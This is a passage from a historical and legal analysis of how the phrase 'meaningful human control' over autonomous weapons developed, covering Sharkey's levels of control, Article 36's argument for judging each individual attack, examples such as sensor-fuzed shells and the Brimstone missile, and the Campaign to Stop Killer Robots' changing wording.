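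His verdicts were not constant, as this comparison shows. The match with the older scale follows from the wording of the two scales.

| Sharkey's level | Older scale | February 2014, with Brehm | March 2014 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Person deliberates first | 1 | Acceptable under strict requirements | Acceptable with adequate consideration | Ideal |
| 2. Person chooses from a list | 2–3 | Might be acceptable | Acceptable with adequate consideration | Could be acceptable |
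| 3. Person approves one target | 4–5 | Unacceptable | Could be acceptable with enough time | Unacceptable |
| 4. Person has a short time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5. No person takes part | 7–10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey changed his mind about approval twice without explaining why in any of the three texts. This matters because "a human in the loop" usually means human approval. If approval is unacceptable, many government assurances are worthless, but if it is acceptable given enough time, governments only have to guarantee that time.

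He rejected it in 2018, citing an experiment by Cummings on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, apparently the one that Cummings and Guerlain reported in detail. They gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to pick a missile to send to a new target. Each student did this twice, once with icons that ranked the computer's three best candidates and once without. Half also heard intelligence that the computer could not take into account, which made its top choice wrong.

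The students decided faster with the icons but were no more accurate overall. They made significantly more mistakes when the computer's recommendation was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain therefore left recommendations out of their next prototype.

Sharkey described this as a result about his third level, but the students were choosing from a ranked list, which is his second, rather than approving or rejecting one option picked by the computer. They were also picking a missile for a target that somebody else had already chosen, so they never had to judge whether an attack was lawful. The experiment is good evidence that ranked lists, which Sharkey also warned about, can mislead people, but it does not show that approving one target is any worse.

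Approval may still be worse, since an officer who sees several options at least has to compare them. The people in the two recent experiments had also committed to an answer before they heard the machine's, which probably made them more resistant to it than someone who sees the machine's choice first. On present evidence, Sharkey's March 2014 position seems the most defensible, and how much time and information the officer has seems to matter more than whether the screen shows one target or five.

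The question has become more pressing since he raised it. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets, in the war against Iran. It reportedly gave senior commanders information for decisions within minutes, instead of the hours or days it once took. Such a system could work at the second or third level, depending on what officers see and how long they look at it.

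The scale also fits poorly with Sharkey's view of guns that defend against incoming fire. Their operators have at best a short time to veto, such as the half-second for C-RAM, which puts the guns at the fourth level. Sharkey and Brehm acknowledged that operators could do little more than switch them on and off. But in March 2014 Sharkey wrote that such guns might be acceptable against military objects, because they stay in one place, repeat a small set of actions, work where there are few civilians, and are watched by people who can shut them down. These reasons are sensible, but they concern the target and the surroundings, so the level of control alone did not settle whether he would accept a weapon.

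### The order of events

Sharkey's levels cannot be the source of the phrase "meaningful human control", because their earliest known version dates from February 2014, ten months after the NGO Article 36's paper. In that version, Sharkey and Brehm wrote that research on supervisory control "allows us to develop a classification", which suggests that they had only recently worked it out.

Sharkey presented the levels again at an ICRC meeting held in Geneva on 26–28 March 2014. His summary in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) refers to a fuller article, then forthcoming in the May–August issue of the journal *Politica & Società*. Sharkey published an academic version in *Staying in the loop* (2016).

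Article 36 influenced Sharkey's use of the word "meaningful". In the March summary he wrote that humans need to exercise "meaningful control" over weapons, citing Article 36's memorandum of November 2013. A month earlier, he and Brehm had mostly written of "engaged human control", using "meaningful" only for the supervision that operators of defensive guns can hardly exercise. They also complained that "human control" could mean pressing a button or programming a weapon for a mission, the two weak forms of control that Article 36 had objected to in 2013.

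Brehm's part in the February article makes it hard to say who contributed what. She worked for the organisation that had coined the phrase, and Sharkey chaired the group whose members had argued longest for human decisions. By early 2014, people from both organisations were working together to define meaningful human control.

The March summary also contains an answer to Arkin, who spoke at the same meeting. If people do badly at a task, Sharkey wrote, it does not follow that a machine would do better, because the task may demand a way of working that does not suit human psychology. This is a fair reply to statistics about soldiers' misconduct, and it suggests redesigning the soldier's job before replacing the soldier. Some of the summary is now dated, such as his listing pattern perception as a human strength and leaving it off his list of what computers do well.

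### ICRAC's conditions and Scharre's objection

At the CCW's first meeting of experts, in May 2014, ICRAC proposed minimum conditions for meaningful human control that closely followed what Sharkey and Brehm had required at the first level. The commander or operator needed full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target and the attack's likely effects, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. ICRAC thus added time and the ability to stop to the requirements Article 36 had set in April 2013, which were information, a positive action to start the attack, and accountability.

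Heather Roff, who spoke for ICRAC (2014) on the legal issues, connected control with blame. A commander is criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes only if she has effective control over them, meaning she can prevent or punish those crimes. Roff argued that effective control over an autonomous weapon is impossible because the weapon acts on probabilities and so is unpredictable. She added that it is unclear what punishing a weapon would mean.

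In its closing statement, which Frank Sauer delivered on 16 May, ICRAC moved much closer to the principles that Mark Gubrud had presented as a personal view in his 2012 essay. It proposed to ground a ban in human control, human responsibility and human dignity, three of Gubrud's four headings. It also warned against letting conflict become "an autonomous force", which was the concern of his fourth. Sauer added that clear standards for meaningful human control could help in checking whether states complied, and that a ban might allow some purely defensive automated systems.

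Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, had also spoken at the meeting, in the same technical session in which Arkin and Sharkey debated, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*. In July 2014 he objected that many weapons that armies already used, and hardly anyone wanted to ban, would fail ICRAC's conditions.

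The Tomahawk illustrates his point. The US Navy could fire it at a target about 1,000 miles away, and nobody could redirect the version used in the 1991 Gulf War after launch. Cummings and Guerlain wrote that the new model needed human control "where none previously existed". A ship's crew that fired the old one could not see who had entered the target area since the strike was planned, and could not call the missile back. An artillery crew has the same problem for a shorter time, and nobody can recall a bullet. If control over such weapons is not meaningful, "meaningful" does not single out anything new about autonomous weapons.

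One possible reply to Scharre's objection is to use Sharkey's scale without ICRAC's added conditions that the person can react to changes and stop the attack. The Tomahawk attack would then belong at the first level, because a person selected the target and had time to think about it. But the attack would still count as fully controlled if the missile hit a school bus that arrived after the launch, and the conditions were meant to prevent such deaths.

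In 2018 Sharkey restated his requirements as five "necessary conditions", with one small change. The commander now had to be fully aware of the target area when "initiating" the attack, rather than at the time of the attack. This may be easier for a ship's crew with recent intelligence to meet when firing a Tomahawk, but the crew would still need a way to stop the missile. ICRAC's allowance for defensive systems doesn't cover the Tomahawk, which is an offensive weapon.

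Another reply is to require different amounts of control in different circumstances. In a paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted Sharkey's levels so that the level required depended on the mission and the place. This is probably the best answer that ICRAC's members produced, since it also explains why Sharkey could accept guns that shoot down missiles. But it came five years after the objection, and such a rule is harder to write into a treaty than a single list of conditions.

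Scharre preferred a lower threshold for everyone. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) asked that people make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that the weapon be well tested and its operators well trained. The old Tomahawk missile easily meets these conditions. An autonomous weapon might also meet them if its commander knew how it behaved and where it was going, which campaigners who wanted the phrase to exclude such weapons could not accept.

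The NGO Article 36 had been more careful than ICRAC about weapons already in service. Its November 2013 memorandum treated limits on a weapon's search area and search time as part of how commanders control the weapon.

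## Why the control had to be over individual attacks

Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks", but people who repeat the phrase usually leave those words out. UNIDIR noticed this in 2014 and printed the phrase as a heading with a blank after the word "over". What a government has to do depends on how it fills the blank. Control over weapon systems could mean little more than careful design and testing. Control over what the ICRC calls critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) would involve a person in those steps, but one person might supervise many of them at once. Control over individual attacks requires somebody to judge each attack.

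### The attack as the unit of judgement

In April 2013 Article 36 ruled out weapons that carry out several attacks that "require specific timely consideration", but it gave no argument for the rule. It accepted that one attack might include "a number of specific target objects".

Article 36 then made the argument in *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, its memorandum for the CCW's meeting of experts in May 2014. The rules of international humanitarian law apply to individual attacks, it wrote, and "it is over individual attacks that commanders must make legal judgements". To make such a judgement, a commander has to be able to predict how the weapon will behave and what effects it will have in that attack.

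*Additional Protocol I* gives this some support. Article 57, where Queguiner began his review of the rules for the ICRC's journal, places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and, as the ICRC's *Precautions in Attack* notes, an attacker must cancel an attack that turns out to be prohibited. In a 2016 background paper, the NGO combined these duties with distinction, proportionality and the rule that an object is a military objective only if attacking it offers an advantage in the circumstances at the time. It concluded that a machine may not go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a legal judgement about each.

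Suppose a commander authorises a weapon to destroy armoured vehicles anywhere in a province for a week. She has judged that armoured vehicles there are worth destroying and that the total harm to civilians will be acceptable. But she has not considered the vehicle that the weapon finds beside a clinic on Thursday, or whether destroying it still matters after the front has moved. The 2016 paper warned that an operation judged only in broad terms could be permissible overall while containing many individually unlawful actions.

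Christof Heyns took nearly the same position at a conference in Florence in April 2014, and the May memorandum quoted him in support. He wanted people to keep meaningful control "over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack". Article 36 did not comment on the difference in wording. One decision to launch could cover the whole week in the province, so Heyns's wording does not exclude the case that "individual attacks" was meant to exclude.

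### A shell that finds its own target

In both memoranda, of November 2013 and May 2014, Article 36 asked states to explain in detail how they controlled the weapons they already had, instead of trying to define control from first principles. It questioned how a government that could not do this could promise that a future weapon would comply with the law. It also did not want manufacturers' claims about what was feasible to determine what was acceptable.

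Its main example was the sensor-fuzed shell, which is fired from an ordinary artillery gun and picks its own target in the last seconds of flight. Two European models are the German SMArt 155 and BONUS, which Sweden and France developed together. EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!* describes the SMArt 155 in detail. Most of the figures come from the manufacturers' presentations, Gerhardsson's *155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (2002) and Wich's *Rocket Artillery in Future Scenarios, First Answer* (2007).

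1. The crew of a SMArt gun sets a time fuze and fires the shell like any other. BONUS can fly up to 35 km.
2. Above the target area the shell ejects two smaller munitions. In SMArt, a cross between a balloon and a parachute slows each one and leaves it tilted and spinning, so that its sensors sweep the ground as it falls.
3. The search starts about 150 m up for SMArt and 175 m up for BONUS. Each munition covers up to 35,000 and 32,000 square metres respectively, which is four or five football pitches. BONUS falls at 45 metres a second, so it searches for less than four seconds.
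4. If the sensors register a match, the warhead fires at once and drives a slug of metal through the vehicle's roof.
5. If nothing matches, the munition destroys itself.

The commander's control ends when the gun fires. By then she has chosen where the munition will search, and its designers have fixed how long it can search and what it will treat as a target. Article 36 concluded that human control over such a weapon depends on the description of the target and on the area and time in which the weapon searches alone.

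A sensor cannot detect whether something is a lawful target, only a shape or heat pattern that usually goes with one, which Article 36 called a "proxy indicator". The NGO wrote that a sensor-fuzed weapon might identify a tractor, a lorry or a school bus as a valid target because of its heat. The memoranda simplify here, because SMArt, one such weapon, also has two radar channels, so heat alone may not be enough to set it off.

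In May 2014 Article 36 repeated its 2012 complaint that nobody had made clear which civilian objects would match the weapons' target profiles, and added that manufacturers and armies had published no tests. This was nearly right, but Gerhardsson had presented slides with results for 25 BONUS munitions tested with targets in their search areas. Nineteen detected the target, three fired on false alarms and three destroyed themselves on reaching the ground. The slides do not identify what caused the false alarms, so a commander could not use them to judge the risk to a school bus using a road in the search area.

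The case for such shells is strong. According to EDR Magazine, the German army's artillery school estimated that destroying 18 enemy guns would take fewer than 150 SMArt shells, compared with more than 20,000 ordinary ones. Firing fewer shells would almost certainly be better for civilians living near the guns. Neither memorandum asked states to give the shells up. Article 36 wanted to know what made them acceptable so that it could tell when a later weapon did not meet the same conditions.

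### Brimstone

The May memorandum added a second example, Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile carried by jets. The Royal Air Force's own handbook called it "fully autonomous". The crew enters the target's position and the points where the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself, according to *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a presentation by a squadron's weapons leader. Between the first two points, the missile's radar compares whatever it finds with a stored signature. The crew can send several missiles to search one area, assign each missile a different vehicle in a column, or spread up to 12 missiles over neighbouring areas.

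In *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, Marsh (2014), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, quoted at length the air force's description, which gave cars, buses and buildings as examples of what the missile rejects. Article 36 summarised the same description without the examples. Marsh also reported that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor the missile until impact. The examples matter because, if the missile could already reject a bus, it is not obvious why anyone needed to watch it.

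According to Marsh's source, Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, a school bus full of children looks much the same to the radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. A missile built to find tanks could reject both, which was fine when the enemy had tanks. In Afghanistan the enemy drove pickups, so a missile that rejected them was useless, and one that accepted them would probably accept the bus too. This suggests that the proxy indicator became inadequate because the targets were different, although the sensor was as good as before.

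The reported rule is less well documented than the change to the missile. British rules of engagement are confidential, as Article 36 had noted in 2013, so the account of the rule rests on one article in the defence press. But the air force urgently requested a laser seeker in 2007, according to CSIS, an American think tank, and the modified missile entered service the following year. A person could then guide it to a particular vehicle. This was useful evidence for Article 36, since an armed force had apparently decided for its own reasons that a signature and a search area did not give it enough control.

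In September 2011 British aircraft over Libya fired about two dozen Brimstones in a single salvo, using the missiles' radar to send each to its own target. NATO had already located a large concentration of armoured vehicles, and observers saw seven or eight of them on fire afterwards. *Brimstone* (2023), from the manufacturer MBDA, still lists this fire-and-forget mode alongside the laser-guided ones. So the same missile may need a person watching it in one place and not in another, and a test of the weapon alone would miss this.

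### How a commander's knowledge thins out

Article 36 argued that a commander can be expected to know what else in the search area is at risk if the area is small and fixed and the search is short. As the area and the time grow, she knows less. Neither memorandum gives figures for this, but a simple calculation shows how quickly her knowledge declines. Every figure in it is illustrative except the shell's search area.

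The number of civilian vehicles expected in a weapon's search area at any moment is their density multiplied by the area. Suppose there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, as there might be in farming country near a front. The two munitions from one BONUS shell together search at most 0.064 square kilometres, and 2 × 0.064 is about 0.13, so roughly one shell in eight would come down over a civilian vehicle. A weapon that loiters over 100 square kilometres would have 200 civilian vehicles below it.

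Time makes the difference larger. If the shell arrives 90 seconds after the commander last saw the area, a civilian car driving at 40 km/h can travel one kilometre before it lands. If the loitering weapon searches for two hours, the car can travel 80 kilometres.

| | One shell | Loitering weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area searched | 0.064 km² | 100 km² |
| Civilian vehicles in that area at any moment | 0.13 | 200 |
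| Time since the commander's last look | 90 seconds | Up to 2 hours |
| Area from which a vehicle could have arrived | About 4 km² | About 23,000 km² |
| Civilian vehicles matching the indicator, if one in 100 does | 0.0013 | 2 |

An observer or a small drone can watch four square kilometres, and the commander can wait until the road is empty. In an area of 23,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Wales, she can't know about particular vehicles, only how many there usually are. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about projectiles in general, arguing that control depends on the time between a decision and its consequences, and on what might change in between.

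The last row shows how the target description and the search area together affect the number of wrong matches. If one civilian vehicle in 100 matched the description, about one shell in 800 would have a wrongly matching vehicle beneath it. The loitering weapon would have two below it at any moment, not counting traffic that arrives later. An engineer could respond by improving the loitering weapon's sensor. If it wrongly matched only one vehicle in 100,000, the weapon would be nearly as safe as the shell by this measure, even though it searched about 1,600 times the area.

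This is the development Article 36 warned against, in which claims of better sensors justify "ever wider areas for longer periods of time". Even a sensor that recognises tanks perfectly, and never mistakes a bus for one, does not register a family sheltering beside a tank or a crew trying to surrender. A wider area also contains more real tanks whose surroundings the commander has never seen, and she is supposed to make a judgement about each of them. If future sensors could report all of that too, the argument from the commander's lack of knowledge would no longer be enough, and Article 36 would have to rely on its claim that such judgements belong to people.

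Armed forces have had practical reasons to worry about the same thing. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that searched for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre reported that naval officers recalled the Navy withdrawing it because nobody had a clear idea how to use it. Without knowing where the ships were, officers did not know where to fire it. In a newer version of the Israeli Harpy, a person chooses the target.

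The NGO's approach also resembles later proposals from outside the campaign. For example, Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, recommended testing for meaningful human control by time, geography and discernment.

### What counts as one attack

How strict the rule is depends on how an attack is defined. *Additional Protocol I* defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which sets no limit on size. In May 2014 Article 36 wrote that the boundaries of an individual attack should be an important element of future discussion, but went no further. *Meaningful Human Control*, Roff and Moyes's paper for the CCW's 2016 meeting, also left open how far away in distance or time a person could be from the act.

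Article 36 gave its fullest answer in its paper for that meeting. It wrote that an attack can include several uses of force against several objects, but needs some "spatial, temporal, or conceptual boundaries" if the law is to work. In its example, a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles of a fighting group might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. If the vehicles are spread over an ever wider area, at some point she understands too little to make a legal judgement. The NGO admitted that the law alone does not fix that point. By this reasoning, the Libyan salvo was probably one attack, since NATO had found the vehicles together beforehand.

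Article 36 mainly feared that the meaning of "attack" would stretch. Autonomy might let commanders treat what they would now regard as a whole operation as one attack, and states' legal reviews would then test weapons against a rule that the weapons had loosened. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the advantage to be counted was that of "the attack considered as a whole", according to ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. This declaration concerns how to count advantage and does not make attacks any larger, but it could help Britain to stretch the word. A government that adds up the advantage over a long mission could easily argue that the commander has to judge the mission as a whole. In April 2016, Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* asked the government to set out what autonomous weapons implied for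 the concept of "individual attack".

The protocol does contain one limit that Article 36 did not use in these papers. Under Article 51, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one, so a commander could not call the destruction of every army truck in a city a single attack. The rule covers only places where civilians are concentrated, and it would not stop her from doing so in open country or at sea.

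UNIDIR pointed to a precedent for time limits in the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines, under which a drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. It also saw that an armed force might get round such a limit by reactivating the weapon at the end of each period. Whether reactivation would be a new attack depends on whether anybody reassesses the situation first.

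This suggests that the NGO's definition is partly circular. It defines an attack as whatever a commander can know enough about to judge, then requires her to judge each attack. Requiring control over individual attacks therefore adds less to the information requirement of April 2013 than it first appears to. But it does oblige a person to stop and decide again when they no longer know enough to judge, however well informed the last decision was.

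### Guns that shoot down missiles

Defensive guns such as the Phalanx are the obvious difficulty, since nobody orders each shot. Article 36 included missile defences and sentry robots in a list of weapons whose limits it wanted states to explain, but did not say whether such guns gave people enough control. UNIDIR suggested studying why guns like the Phalanx had caused so little concern.

The April 2013 wording could allow missile-defence systems. Several attacks are a problem only if they "require" separate consideration, and an incoming missile arguably requires none. Nobody has to ask whether it is a civilian, and the area around a warship at sea usually contains few people. The indicator is narrow and the area is small, though a gun may stay switched on for hours. This argument holds only if everything that matches the indicator is a missile. The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied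 aircraft in 2003 were also defending a fixed area against missiles, and those targets did require consideration.

For existing weapons, this draws the line close to where Scharre drew it, although he had rejected ICRAC's stricter conditions. He called a weapon semi-autonomous if a person selects the specific target "or particular group of targets", so a sensor-fuzed shell fired at a known group of tanks would count as semi-autonomous. He counted only two existing weapons as fully autonomous, the Harpy and the PMK-2 (a sea mine that releases a torpedo). Article 36 did not discuss either weapon in its memoranda, but the Harpy would be hard to approve under its criteria, because it searches a wide area and, as Sharkey had pointed out, cannot tell an air-defence battery from a school rooftop.

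## How the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took up the phrase

The NGO Article 36 helped lead the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so its wording could spread easily within the coalition. The word "meaningful" appeared in the Campaign's texts within five weeks of the launch. "Control" took longer to replace words such as "intervention" and "supervision", and most members never adopted "individual attacks". Throughout this time, the Campaign demanded a ban.

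### The coalition and its demand

Representatives of seven NGOs founded the Campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, a month before Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. By the launch, nine organisations sat on the steering committee, according to the launch release that Mines Action Canada posted. They were:

- Human Rights Watch, whose Mary Wareham became the Campaign's coordinator
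- ICRAC, the academics' group
- Article 36
- Mines Action Canada and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, both veterans of the landmine campaign
- the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Jody Williams had set up with five other winners of the Nobel Peace Prize
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which work against weapons of mass destruction
- the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF)
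- IKV Pax Christi, a Dutch peace organisation

On 22 April 2013 the committee held a day-long conference in London for 60 people from 33 NGOs, and launched the Campaign the next day. The Campaign wanted a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws. Any NGO, community group or professional association could join if it supported the ban and was willing to work for it. Williams had already called for a ban in an April 2011 article, and Article 36 had done so in March 2012.

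The Campaign gave both of the reasons that ICRAC's members had argued over. Williams said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions crossed "a fundamental moral line". The release also listed practical objections: robots would lack the judgement that the law of war requires, it would be unclear who was responsible for their mistakes, and the weapons could start an arms race and make war more likely.

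### The changing wording

In its launch release, the Campaign defined the weapons it wanted to ban as those able to select and attack targets "without any human intervention". It also expressed concern about weapons without "human supervision", while Sharkey spoke of "human involvement" and Williams called human control essential. Nobody used the word "meaningful", not even Thomas Nash of Article 36, who said a ban was necessary and achievable.

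Nash and his colleague Richard Moyes gave the British press a different message that week. In IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*, Nash said the government needed "a watertight policy requiring meaningful human control over every individual attack". Moyes asked for the same commitment and added, "It doesn't seem a lot to ask." They seem to have kept the two messages apart, asking the world for a treaty as members of the Campaign and, as Article 36, asking British ministers to explain themselves. The reporter missed this distinction and credited Article 36 with launching the Campaign.

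Over the next year, the Campaign and its members repeatedly described the weapons, in several different ways. The Campaign issued press releases before the UN Human Rights Council debated the subject, *UN: Start Pursuing a Permanent Ban on Killer Robots* (2013), and before the CCW met in November, *UN: Seize the opportunity for action on killer robots* (2013). Beatrice Fihn of WILPF read out the Campaign's *Statement to the Human Rights Council* (2013), its first to any UN body.

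For the CCW meeting in November, Human Rights Watch issued a press release and circulated a memorandum on the need for new law. The next day it addressed the delegates, as did Article 36 (2013). Before the CCW's meeting of experts in May 2014, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014). At that meeting, Wareham (2014) made an opening statement for the Campaign and spoke again on the last day.

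| Date | Speaker or author | Wording | What it referred to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 April 2013 | The Campaign, launch release | "without any human intervention" | The weapons to ban |
| Launch week | Nash, in IBTimes UK | "meaningful human control over every individual attack" | The policy Britain should adopt |
| 28 May 2013 | Peter Asaro, in a release from the Campaign | "without meaningful human supervision or control" | The weapons to stop |
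| 28 May 2013 | The Campaign, same release | "without any human intervention" | The weapons to ban |
| 30 May 2013 | The Campaign, Human Rights Council | "without meaningful human intervention" | The weapons to ban |
| 13 November 2013 | The Campaign, press release | "without human intervention" | The weapons to ban |
| 13 November 2013 | Human Rights Watch, press release | "meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions" | What the CCW should work out how to ensure |
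| 13 November 2013 | Human Rights Watch, memorandum | "without meaningful human intervention" | The weapons to ban |
| 14 November 2013 | Human Rights Watch, CCW | "meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions" | A moral principle |
| 14 November 2013 | Wareham for the Campaign, CCW | "without human supervision" | The weapons to ban |
| 14 November 2013 | Article 36, CCW | "meaningful human control over individual attacks" | What states should define |
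| May 2014 | Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic | "without meaningful human involvement" | The weapons to ban |
| 13 May 2014 | Wareham for the Campaign, CCW | "without meaningful human control" | The weapons to ban |
| 16 May 2014 | Wareham for the Campaign, CCW | "meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions" | What many states had stressed |

Asaro may have come to the word "meaningful" without Article 36, since he had written in 2012 of people being "meaningfully involved". *Consensus* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the Human Rights Council debate, repeated Asaro's words about "supervision or control" without quotation marks.

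Article 36's influence is easier to see by November, when Human Rights Watch was using the full phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 was giving the same delegates its own memorandum on the phrase that week, and the two groups sat on the same steering committee. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* suggests that the phrase was in use even earlier. It reports that Asaro and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch stressed the need for meaningful human control at the Campaign's briefings in May, though Article 36's staff may have paraphrased the speakers.

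The change from "any" to "meaningful" affects which weapons a ban would cover. A C-RAM operator's half-second veto is some human intervention, so a ban on weapons that attack "without any human intervention" would not cover the gun, but a ban on weapons that attack without "meaningful" intervention might. The Campaign used both wordings in the same week in May 2013 and went back to the narrower "any" in November, so the steering committee probably never treated the adjective as a decision about scope. *Losing Humanity* had already extended the definition to weapons with very limited supervision, so campaigners may have thought they were only describing the same weapons in fewer words.

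"Individual attacks" became "targeting and attack decisions". The Campaign had already used that expression in its launch release, which said it wanted to prohibit taking people out of the loop for "targeting and attack decisions on the battlefield". Human Rights Watch and Wareham seem to have joined it to Article 36's "meaningful human control". The new version is easier to understand, but it no longer requires a separate judgement for each attack.

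### Christof Heyns

Heyns's UN report of 9 April 2013, which he finished before Article 36 published its paper, does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". He used "meaningful" to describe international engagement, but not control. The closest he came was to argue that a human being somewhere has to make the decision to use lethal force and bear moral responsibility for each life lost. He based this on an assumption he found in most legal and moral codes, and on Asaro's argument that the law of war implicitly requires a human decision.

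Heyns also answered the claim that setting a robot's parameters is enough control. He expected people to remain in a "wider loop", programming a robot's goals and deciding when to activate it. He still classed such a robot as out of the loop, because it would turn those goals into tasks and carry them out by itself. Article 36 made a similar objection to the British government ten days later.

Heyns asked states to halt the testing, production, transfer and use of such weapons nationally until they had agreed on an international framework, but he did not call for a ban. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year. He treated the question of whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill as an "overriding consideration", since if it is wrong, no technical skill could justify the weapons, but he left the answer to others.

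Wareham (2013) wrote in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that Heyns had consulted members of the Campaign for his report and that they gave him input on several occasions. He also spoke at a workshop that Pugwash held in Birmingham in March 2013. The Campaign's first "action alert" to members, on 30 April, in turn included a sample letter asking foreign ministers to endorse his recommendations, including the moratorium, which the Campaign called a first step towards a ban. In November, Sharkey repeated almost word for word Heyns's question about whether machines should decide to kill.

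When Heyns presented the report in Geneva on 30 May, he used language closer to Article 36's. He said that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as the news agency AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013). He could have heard the words from Article 36's staff, who were in Geneva that week, or he could have chosen "meaningful" as an ordinary adjective. Control "in one way or another" is also a much weaker requirement than control over every attack. His Florence speech of April 2014 was more exact, calling for meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack.

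### Scientists and the public

In October 2013 ICRAC released a call for a ban, endorsed by 272 engineers, roboticists, computer scientists and other experts from 37 countries. According to the Campaign's November release, they opposed weapons that decide by themselves to use violent force "without any human control". Read literally, that describes weapons hardly any government would defend, as Article 36 pointed out a month later. The experts presumably meant that no human would control the decision to fire, but a government could have agreed with their text and kept a weapon whose operator only approves the machine's choices.

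Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had welcomed *Losing Humanity*, tested whether the public objected as strongly as Human Rights Watch believed, as she explained in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). YouGov polled 1,000 Americans for her on 10–12 May 2013, less than three weeks after the launch. The margin of error was 3.6 percentage points (Carpenter, *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, 2013).

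The first question described weapons that choose and fire on targets "without a human in the loop". Of those asked, 55% opposed the trend towards using them in war (39% strongly and 16% somewhat), 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. On the second question, 53% supported the campaign against the weapons and 19% opposed it.

Article 36 cited the survey as a sign of public feeling. Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), where Carpenter first discussed her results, adds that many unsure respondents wrote comments leaning towards caution. The most common reason for supporting the weapons was that they would protect American troops. Carpenter also found the strongest opposition among active-duty troops, but this finding deserves little weight because a sample of 1,000 matched to the population would include only about half a dozen such troops.

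Her second question described the campaigners as seeking "a global treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life", but they had asked for a treaty banning a type of weapon. The 53% therefore supported something closer to a requirement of human control than the Campaign's own demand was at the time.

Later research showed that public opinion depends a good deal on what people are told. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reported a survey experiment that found similar opposition among people given no extra information. Support rose when the survey presented the weapons as more effective than the alternatives or as a way to protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to claim the weapons violated the public conscience, which the Martens Clause treats as a source of protection.

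Carpenter replied in the comments that Horowitz had asked people only about short-term military need and left out harm to civilians. She argued that he had measured what people found expedient, whereas conscience concerns what they find moral. She has a point about the Martens Clause, but Horowitz's result is the better guide to politics, because a government that wants such weapons will also stress military need and leave out harm to civilians.

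The Campaign later commissioned international polls from Ipsos. In December 2018, 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed killer robots (Human Rights Watch, *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots*, 2019). Two years later, 62% of respondents in 28 countries did (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong*, 2021). Amnesty International took the increase from 56% in January 2017 as a sign that opposition was growing, but the earlier poll covered only 23 countries. In the United States, 52% were opposed in 2018, which shows no increase since Carpenter's survey, although the questions were different.

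Two-thirds of the opponents in 2018 said that machines should not be allowed to kill because it would cross a moral line. This fits the principle that people must decide, but it is weaker evidence of support for Article 36's formula. The questions were about machines that attack without human intervention, not about how much a person should know before approving an attack or whether each attack needs its own approval.

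### Common ground in Geneva, May 2014

When the CCW's experts met on 13–16 May 2014, the Campaign had 51 member organisations in 24 countries, up from about 45 in November. It sent 40 people to Geneva and held an event every day. Asaro spoke to the delegates as an invited expert and called for a norm of meaningful human control over "each and every use of violent force", while ICRAC proposed its minimum conditions. On the last day, Reaching Critical Will (2014), WILPF's disarmament programme, argued for meaningful human control over "every individual attack". Some Campaign members used Article 36's full formula, but Wareham did not when she spoke for the whole coalition.

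Wareham asked the meeting to look seriously at what counted as "meaningful" human control. In *Report on Activities*, published that September, Wareham (2014) wrote that the need for such control over targeting and attack decisions had "emerged as the primary point of common ground" and that most of the nations that spoke had stressed this need.

The ICRC's delegates at the meeting also remarked on how often speakers had mentioned the phrase, and Heyns saw a consensus emerging. But Wareham named only ten governments, while 30 had made statements in the opening session alone, so her list does not show that "most" did. The Campaign also had a reason to emphasise agreement, because it wanted states to agree in November to longer and more formal talks.

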